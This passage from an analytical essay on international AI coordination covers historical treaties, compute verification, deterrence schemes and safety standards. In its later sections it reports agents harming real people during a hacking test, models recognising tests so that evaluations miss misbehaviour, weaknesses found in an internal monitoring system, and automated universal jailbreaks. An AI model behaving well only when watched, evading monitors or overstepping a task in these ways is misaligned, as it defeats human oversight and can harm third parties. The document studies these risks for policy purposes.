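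Downs and colleagues think the Montreal Protocol was shallow, citing research suggesting that it mostly required cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. This argument fits the first cuts in rich countries better than the complete phase-out that China and India joined. But substitutes made the later cuts cheaper too, so the protocol is weak evidence that countries will give up something valuable that they cannot replace.

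AI does not yet have an equivalent of the substitutes that replaced CFCs. If researchers found a way to make powerful models safe at little extra cost, a common safety standard might work much as the CFC limits did. Companies and countries unable to apply the standard would get help, and those that refused would face limits on chip sales. But a country that kept building more powerful AI might gain a lasting military advantage, whereas continuing to make CFCs brought only cheaper refrigerators. A fund of a few hundred million dollars would not compensate a country for giving up the chance of that advantage.

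### The Biological Weapons Convention

Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not require routine inspections. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

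Lack of capacity can't explain the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, because the government only had to stop its weapons programme. The obvious explanation is an incentive problem, since the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and the Soviet Union apparently preferred to be the only superpower that had them. However, some former Soviet scientists have said they believed the Americans were cheating too. If their leaders also believed this, inspections in America might have reassured them. The size of the Soviet programme makes it hard to believe that this suspicion was the whole explanation, but without inspections neither government could show the other that it had stopped.

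The meaning of compliance was also uncertain. The convention allows members to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, and a vaccine factory can use much the same equipment as one that makes weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Members spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

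This case resembles a ban on dangerous uses of AI more closely than the other three do. The same model can help design a vaccine or a pathogen, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn a company's secrets. Training a frontier model is harder to hide than growing bacteria because it takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. But inspectors who found the data centre would still have to work out what it was being used for.

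### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

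No scientist is known to have broken the 1974 pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments, although it had no inspectors or legal penalties. The problem was mostly missing coordination, because many biologists shared the worry and could safely wait if their competitors did. A public letter from leading scientists requesting the pause was enough to solve it. The letter described the experiments clearly enough for a biologist to recognise them, and everyone could comply by not doing them. Detection was imperfect, but a scientist who cheated to get ahead would have had to publish the results to get credit, which would have revealed the breach.

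Biologists also lacked a capability. They had no agreed way to do the experiments safely, and they used the pause to develop one. At Asilomar they discussed special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, which gave them practical conditions for resuming the experiments. AI developers would need something similar to end a pause, such as tests that could show when a new model was safe to train.

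Downs and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the pause was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment. A biologist who waited seven months lost some time and perhaps a discovery. Hardly any industry existed to lose money, since Genentech, the first prominent company built on the technique, was founded only in 1976. By contrast, AI companies already have large revenues and enormous spending commitments that depend on better models. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* resemble Berg's group in their expertise and their worries, but most of them can't stop their employers' work by pausing their own.

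## Could the parties check on one another?

Unlike a biologist who broke the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, an AI company can profit from a forbidden model while using it only in private. Rivals that are willing to hold back if the others do therefore need a way to check whether the others are holding back.

### What there is to observe

| Commitment | What the other parties need to know | Why it is hard to find out |
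|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Whether anything went unreported | Nobody can ask about an incident they have never heard of |
| Common tests | Whether the model that passed is the one in use | A developer may have many versions of a model |
| Pacing | How a company uses its newest models internally | Permitted and forbidden work run on the same chips |
| Pause | Whether anyone is training a model above the limit | The chips may be spread over many small sites |

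Improvements in AI software are harder to detect than missiles, which a country has to build, test in flight and store. A software improvement may be a few lines of code or an idea in a researcher's head, and it makes every chip a country already owns more useful. If computing needs fall threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, 10,000 chips could do next year what would take 30,000 today, and inspectors who counted the chips every month could miss the change.

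Most proposals focus on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, points out that chips are also physical objects, unlike data and algorithms. It concludes that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion assumes that small data centres can train a model together, that software improves quickly, and that a treaty would cover even secret military uses. Rules on AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then, because weapons move around and armies won't let rivals examine them.

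*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates verification into two parts. The parties must check that declared computing follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared large-scale computing. The second check matters because even perfect records from every known data centre are of little use if there is also a secret one.

### Finding the chips

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Each country would declare its chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Auditors at the factories would record where each new chip went.

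Governments could start checking on one another at once if they let inspectors in. The main weakness of these checks is the chips that were sold before anyone was counting them. *Additional research for Plan A*, published with a proposed US-China deal discussed below, estimates that a country could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without leaving clear evidence. The researchers disagreed about this estimate and remain quite uncertain.

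A secret project with one percent of the world's computing power may be harmless during a short pause. But if the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, and the project keeps up with the latest methods, then in a little over four years it could train a model that would take all of the world's computing power today. Gaming chips are another gap, because the best of them are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A treaty has to cover them, limit what they can do, or accept that some AI work will escape it.

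Satellites can help detect large data centres without anyone's permission, because these sites need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, and give off heat that infrared sensors can pick up. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to combine satellite images with intercepted communications, human sources and chip sales records, much as they track nuclear material. The images can't show what the chips are computing, and small sites are easy to overlook. They are most useful for checking a government's declaration of its sites, because a government that leaves out a large one can't be sure that nobody has photographed it.

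Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the time it took to reply would show roughly how far away it was. This would spare countries many visits from inspectors, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret digital key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Training a model draws power in a different pattern from answering users' questions, so power meters in a data centre can give some idea of what it is doing without revealing any data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work well on its own against a government trying to disguise forbidden training.

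Some chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. The chip supplies evidence that the agreed program ran. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined all inspected a piece of code, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks the technology is good enough for checks on commercial models, but would not rely on it to stop the United States or China from stealing state secrets. A government would also have to trust whoever made the chip, since nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

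Many researchers therefore prefer to put the monitoring equipment outside the chips. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that they have mostly agreed on a basic design. The operator declares what its chips are doing, and the other party checks this with devices added to the data centre and a small, separate group of computers. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one version:

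1. Simple devices called network taps copy the data that passes through the cables connected to the AI servers.
2. For each piece of data, the tap computes a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the data without revealing it. The other party receives the hash, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the other party picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed facility, and can't substitute other data because the hash would be different.
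4. Computers in the facility repeat the work and check that they get the same output. The facility reports only what the parties agreed it would, such as whether there was a breach.

Checking a random sample of jobs takes much less computing than checking them all. If the facility repeats one job in every hundred, and a violation takes 500 jobs, the chance that none of them is checked is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. A government that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid detection every time, so it can't keep trying until something works, as an ordinary hacker can. All of this assumes that taps capture all the data passing between the AI servers and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that carries this data, in a design that doesn't require both sides to trust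 the same processor.

False alarms could be as troublesome as missed violations. Cankaya expects such a system to check millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in a million fails because of a hardware fault, there will be several false alarms every day. A party that treats each one as cheating will soon wreck the agreement, but if the parties get used to ignoring them, a cheater can blame a hardware fault. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing a little more, that ends with a finding that the failure was accidental or deliberate.

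The hardest violation to detect is using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. Suppose a pacing agreement lets a company's newest model write software for customers but not help design its successor. The model, the chips and perhaps much of the code would look the same in both cases. Repeating the work would prove which model did it, but someone would still have to read the output and decide what it was for.

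Inspectors might be able to verify a pause on training by checking the cables that connect chips, without reading any code or output. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in small groups, perhaps 128 to a group, and limiting how much data can pass between a group and the outside. The connection would be fast enough to carry a model's written answers but too slow for the constant exchange of updates that large training runs need. This limit would not stop a company from using an existing model for research.

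### People on the inside

Evidence can come from people as well as equipment, because many people work on frontier AI and some of them would know about a violation. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, or let inspectors interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider both methods simple and nearly ready to use, but say that how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

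If a secret project employs 100 people, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that someone does is 87 percent. With 20 carefully chosen people who each have a 0.5 percent chance, the chance is only 10 percent. Even a large staff is no guarantee, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people who might talk.

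The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would examine how a company trains its models, report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They would not have to wait for someone to come forward. Similarly, bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Amodei wrote in November that they had begun work.

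OpenAI has had outside scrutiny too. METR investigated its agent-swarm incident, and the company is due to hire an outside auditor under the White House accord. An investigator who arrives after an incident has to rely on whatever records remain, but an embedded evaluator might see warning signs beforehand.

Even when evaluators have access, others may not learn what they find. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, companies have redacted METR's findings, and for months only a few people could discuss them. Competitors considering a joint slowdown would need at least a prompt statement that each company was keeping its promise. If the same evaluators worked at all of the companies, they could provide that statement without passing on trade secrets.

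A foreign government would be harder to satisfy. China has little reason to rely on American evaluators whom an American company invited and could send away. It would want its own evaluators there, or evaluators both countries had chosen, and the United States would want the same in China.

### How long the tools would take to build

| Method | Estimated time needed |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips | None, if they have access |
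| Devices outside the chips, such as network taps | Perhaps several months of focused work |
| A tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version |
| New security features built into chips | Several years to design them and replace enough old chips |
| A full system for checking what data centres compute | A few years, and probably no more than five |

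The two middle estimates (months and years, for network taps and new chips) and the estimate for a full system come from Harack and colleagues. The others come from Scher and Thiergart. All the estimates assume a serious effort, which had hardly begun by late 2026. By IFP's count, which it calls optimistic, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification, and none of the technologies is mature.

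Engineers are testing some verification methods on real hardware. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's trial of network taps and repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including the failures. Even if these trials succeed, the methods may not work in a frontier data centre, which is vastly larger than a rack and may belong to a government determined to cheat.

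Building prototypes is fairly cheap. IFP estimates that a modern rack costs over $3 million and an ideal test cluster tens of millions. Installing the equipment everywhere would cost far more. Cankaya thinks companies and governments will accept it only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 percent. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million.

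### How quickly must they catch a cheat?

Verification doesn't have to be instant. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a party gets 7.2 from racing alone, 5 from joint restraint and 4 from joint racing. Suppose the parties face this choice every quarter, and a party that detects cheating races from then on. Let δ be the weight a party gives to the next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's, and L the number of quarters until the other party detects cheating.

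A party that keeps the agreement gets 5 every quarter, which is worth 5/(1 − δ) in all. A cheat gets 7.2 for L quarters and 4 in every quarter after that, which is worth (7.2 − 3.2δ^L)/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

5 ≥ 7.2 − 3.2δ^L, or δ^L ≥ 2.2/3.2, which is about 0.69.

If δ is 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 50, and cheating is worth the following:

| Quarters until detection | Value of cheating |
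|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2 |
| 2 | 46.1 |
| 3 | 48.7 |
| 4 | 51.0 |

Detection must therefore come within three quarters. Even detection after seven quarters would deter a more patient party, with a δ of 0.95. If δ were 0.8, detection would have to come within one quarter. A company that may run out of money next year, or a leader facing an election, could easily be that impatient.

Inspectors also don't need to catch every breach on schedule. With δ at 0.9, a 25 percent chance of catching a cheating party at the end of each quarter is just enough to deter cheating. The party would go uncaught for a year on average, but would risk losing the benefits of the agreement every quarter.

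The calculation overstates how late detection can come if the cheat keeps a lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a head start raised the cheat's payoff after detection from 4 to 4.5, detection would have to come within one quarter instead of three. If it raised the payoff to 5 or more, no delay would be short enough. The other side also needs time to rule out a false alarm and decide what to do. The cheat keeps racing until the other side acts, so detection within a week is of limited use if governments take a year to agree on a response.

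### What inspection gives away

A rival could use a complete list of a country's data centres to choose what to bomb, and inspectors who look closely at a training run may learn how to copy it. The inspecting side has secrets too. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass without making it safer.

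Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. One side would bring its secret data and the other its secret tests, and only the result would leave the building. Software has an advantage over human inspectors because the parties can examine every line of it beforehand and program it to delete the data it has processed. Nobody has yet built such a data centre, and each government would worry that the other had tampered with it.

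Governments could also protect secrets by delaying access to their records, since last year's training methods are less valuable than this year's. But each month of delay gives a party that cheats another month's head start. If a δ of 0.9 allows nine months for detection, and governments insist on waiting six months before opening their records, inspectors have only three months to find a breach.

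Military computing is the most sensitive kind. Exempting it would make an agreement easier to sign but give each government an obvious place to continue restricted work in secret. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing new weapons. They also suggest studying whether armies could keep monitored data centres in movable containers whose location stays secret.

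The less governments can check compliance in detail, the blunter their agreements have to be. IFP argues that an agreement made today would require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, so "pacing" could mean pausing unless verification tools improve. A government that opposes a pause therefore has a good reason to fund verification research.

Even with better verification tools, the parties would still have to agree on terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and who sets the limits. The United States may refuse terms that let China catch up, while China may see terms that preserve a large American advantage as containment.

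### What happens after a breach

The example above assumes that the punishment for cheating is a return to the race. A harsher punishment would deter cheating even if detection were slower. If a cheat's payoff after detection were 2 instead of 4, detection could take as long as eight quarters. The difficulty is finding a punishment that a government would carry out.

Some people think states will punish one another with or without a treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang coined the term "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) for a situation in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might secretly spoil its training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. The three thought the great powers were already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. *Can the U.S. and China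 deny AI* separates their prediction that states will sabotage one another's projects from their recommendation that governments should prepare to do so. The threat is meant to slow everyone down and keep any one country from taking over.

MAIM doesn't require inspectors, but a government has to know when a rival is close to a dangerous breakthrough, and satellite images can't show that. Without this information, it might bomb a data centre that was doing nothing unusual, or find out too late. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls the idea unrealistic and warns that an AI race gives states more reason to strike first. The paper proposes making AI systems harder to attack.

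In *AI 2040*, a long scenario about how the United States and China could cooperate, the research group AI Futures Project tried to combine inspections with a threat. The group published this "Plan A" on 9 July 2026 and was still revising it in late September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*. It presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

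In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China would start by declaring their computing power and stopping all new training. Chips could still run existing models, and inspectors would check that they did nothing else. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that the supply of new chips should be easy to control because the companies and factories involved are all in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. After long negotiations, training would resume under "total research transparency". Companies would have to publish their algorithms and let others use their models, though they would keep the weights secret.

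Publishing algorithms deals with the conflict between secrecy and inspection by giving up much of the secrecy. An inspector can't steal an algorithm that its owner has already published. Publication would also make dangerous methods easier to spot. But the United States would lose much of its lead, and Friedman thinks Washington would refuse that concession.

The plan relies on a threat called "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so each country could easily attack the other's. The chips would also stop running without regular permission from the rival country. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would lose their new data centres, so neither could use them to win the race that followed.

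Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan would make a breach far more dangerous. Plan A pauses software progress while the supply of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make a runaway period of AI self-improvement about five times as fast. A runaway period that would have lasted a year at the start of the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Taking three quarters of a year to detect a breach would then be far too slow, and even a few days might be too long.

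Forethought worries most that the victim of a breach wouldn't retaliate. In nuclear deterrence, each country refrains from attacking because the other would attack it back. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage the victim from retaliating, because a country that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own. The victim would be choosing certain economic ruin over a race that it might still win. China would have even less reason to retaliate, because both countries would keep some older chips in storage. If only those chips were left, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much, under the plan's assumptions for 2040.

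Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems might order the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies before anyone had checked it. Forethought also suggests that the parties stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. A cheat would have less spare computing power to use, and new factories are easier to see than new algorithms. However, better software is more likely to leak to secret projects, and Forethought thinks AI that improves through more computing power is probably easier to make safe. It remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

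A critical essay with the same main title, *AI 2040*, objects that the plan offers no way to settle disputes short of destruction. Smaller penalties, such as a temporary cut in chip supplies, would deter less but be much easier to carry out. If such a penalty reduced a cheat's payoff after detection from 4 to 3.5, the example above would allow four quarters for detection instead of three. A government unsure whether it had found a breach or a broken sensor could also impose the penalty while it investigated, then lift it if the alarm proved false.

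## Do the parties know what a safety standard should require?

Inspectors can confirm that a company ran the tests an agreement requires, but this confirmation is worth little if a dangerous model can pass them. For some dangers, nobody yet knows what a good test would look like.

### From a danger to a rule

To write a safety standard, the parties have to agree on the capability that worries them, a test for it, a threshold, and what a developer must do with a model that exceeds the threshold. Suppose they worry about AI breaking into company networks without human help. They might test each model on a simulated network and set the threshold at one success in ten attempts. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold might have to make it refuse hacking requests, watch customers for misuse, or keep the model off the market.

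Anthropic did something like this alone in 2026. It had its Mythos models in February but held them back from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, a few partners used them to strengthen their own defences. Amodei gave this account in a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He thought Anthropic had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by waiting. Under a common standard, its rivals would have had to accept the same test, threshold and delay.

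Safeguards are hard to specify even when everyone agrees on the danger. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards on many different requests. According to AISI, the method worked against the best-defended systems. A standard that required safeguards would therefore also need a test of whether they work.

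### What a simulated break-in can measure

In December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and must obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. AISI did not plant a route for the model to find.

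Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

This test gives clearer results than most tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model either gets the password or it doesn't, and nobody has to guess at its intentions. It is less clear what the results mean for a real company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's Windows protections, and no security staff were defending the network. A router error also let the models reach internal systems without breaking into the outer ones first. On the other hand, AISI believes the models can probably do more than they showed, according to Engadget's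 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Governments could therefore use the same results to argue for a strict threshold, citing the untested abilities, or a lax one, citing the lack of defenders.

Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than passing is that it has one. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on average has a 28 percent chance of failing 12 times in a row (0.9^12), and an attacker can keep trying. AISI has also found that agents can do more when testers give them more computing power. A standard therefore has to set the number of attempts and the amount of computing power, but a criminal or a foreign army may exceed both.

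Tests also go out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. A graded test might last longer, but its grades have to reflect how difficult the tasks are for models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular's report on its own tests, the model succeeded on 63 percent of "easy" challenges, 30 percent of "medium" ones, 39 percent of "hard" ones and no "elite" ones. The labels evidently didn't quite match the challenges' difficulty for the model, so a threshold based on them could be misleading.

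### Why misalignment is harder to test

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Tests of hacking ability measure what a model can do, but a test for misalignment has to predict what the model will do when it has a real opportunity to cause harm. A misaligned model that expects to be retrained or shut down for misbehaving might behave as well in tests as an aligned one.

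Because there is no decisive test, Anthropic relies on a long argument. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour. It supports the last claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the current models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. It considers several of these enough, each on its own, to make such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If two checks each miss one misaligned model in five, both will miss only one in 25 when their failures are independent, but still one in five when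 the same skill at deception defeats both.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

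If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, a standard that required good evidence of alignment would currently block every frontier model, unless some other company has much better evidence than Anthropic. Today's models would pass if the standard instead accepted limited capability as a reason for confidence, but that reason weakens with each new generation.

Models also increasingly show signs of knowing when they are being tested. In 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

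Safety tests can miss dangerous behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every thousand tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 10,000 tests, the testers are practically certain to see the behaviour. If it recognises 90 percent, only 1,000 tests are informative, and the chance that they all miss the behaviour is 37 percent. If it recognises 99 percent, that chance rises to 90 percent. The testers can't correct for this unless they know how often the model recognises a test, and its output may not show when it has.

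More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous themselves. AISI later disclosed that AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test in 2026. Developers can also rely on monitoring to catch a misaligned model while it is misbehaving. But METR says that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system when they spent three weeks attacking it.

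### How far company thresholds differ

Four companies' published safety frameworks from 2025 included these thresholds:

| Company | Help with biological or chemical weapons | AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with a basic technical background | Two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 average, in one year |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in making known weapons | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
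| Google DeepMind | Help to groups with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Meta | Uniquely enabling a catastrophic attack | None |

The weapons thresholds look similar, but Meta's includes the word "uniquely". A model that gave terrorists no more help than a rival's existing model would therefore fall below Meta's threshold, however dangerous both were. One careless release could loosen the rule for everyone who used Meta's wording.

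The thresholds for AI research differ more plainly, at roughly twice the old pace for Anthropic and five times for OpenAI, and they use different baseline periods. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a treaty used that baseline, Anthropic would clearly be below a limit of five times, but nobody could say whether it had breached a limit of two times.

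Even a company's own threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research in its August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had studied extensive private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so a rival company or government could not judge for itself.

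Crossing a threshold doesn't always oblige a company to stop. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the third version of Anthropic's framework separates what the company will do alone from what it wants everyone to be required to do. The new version also dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company in a stag hunt might well write such clauses, but so might one that wanted an excuse to keep racing. The Korea Times says companies move their thresholds as the race intensifies because they fear losing their edge.

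### What governments learned by testing together

Government institutes have tried to make test results comparable. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union set up a network of AI safety institutes. Its members include the United States and Britain but not China. The network has published three joint testing exercises, and the United States did not take part in the third.

That exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Some tasks were requests for help with fraud, and others gave the agent a chance to leak private information. Human judges and two AI judges decided whether each agent had behaved safely.

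The AI judges disagreed with the humans in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as safe, such as whether an agent asked to send medical data to a doctor should remove the patient's name first. When some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans marked this as a failure, while some AI judges marked it as a pass.

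Suppose a standard had required an agent to behave safely in at least half of the tasks. Human judges found that the better agent did so in 57 percent of the English tasks. With only 156 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the agent's true rate could be on either side of the threshold even if the judges were right about every task.

An agent can also pass because it is too incompetent to complete a harmful task. In Farsi, agents that went along with a harmful request often finished only part of it, because they were worse at using the tools. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi results, expects models to become less safe in that language as they improve. A threshold based on harm done would therefore treat a weak model as safe even if it would do more harm once upgraded.

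Small details also affected the hacking tests that Britain led. One set of instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Technical faults appeared in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. The setting that controls variation in a model's answers greatly affected one model's scores but hardly affected the other's. If two governments tested the same model separately, they could easily get different results without either cheating.

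Seah and colleagues studied the methods more than the models, so finding these problems was a success. In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers the choice of tests, settings and scoring rules, while guidance on agents is still to come, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This part of the problem seems solvable with time and staff.

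It is harder to determine how a score relates to real harm. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that in February the network still had not settled whether evaluators should use risk models, which explain how what an evaluation measures could lead to harm. Without such an explanation, governments could agree on every score and still have no reason to set the threshold at 50 percent instead of 80.

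The parties would also have to trust whoever ran the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each joint exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. Countries without their own testing capacity might help write a standard and then have to trust another government's results.

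### What would the extra time be for?

If nobody can write a good standard for misalignment yet, developers could slow down until somebody can. Amodei thinks this made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because researchers had nothing useful to study. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment.

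The tests described above support part of this argument, since the models of 2023 could not have attempted most of them. But if the models of 2028 differ as much from today's as today's do from those of 2023, lessons learned now may not carry over either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly with scale.

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei is too optimistic and gives no good reason to believe that Anthropic can build much more powerful AI safely, or that it would find out in time if it couldn't. If the necessary methods don't exist, Mowshowitz sees no reason to expect them within two years, and he thinks a pause should end when they exist instead of on a fixed date.

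Others doubt that more time is what developers need. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in 2026, is quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as arguing that the companies aren't nearly careful enough and that the remedy has to go deeper than specific rules. A careless company could waste an extra year. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* contends that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the measures they need are more readily available and less sweeping than either side of the debate supposes. If so, ordinary security work would remove much of the danger, and waiting would add little.

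Amodei's view leads to a treaty that paces development, while Mowshowitz's leads to one that pauses it until a set condition is met. Their supporters might agree to slow down for two years and then disagree about what to do in the third.

### Same values, different estimates

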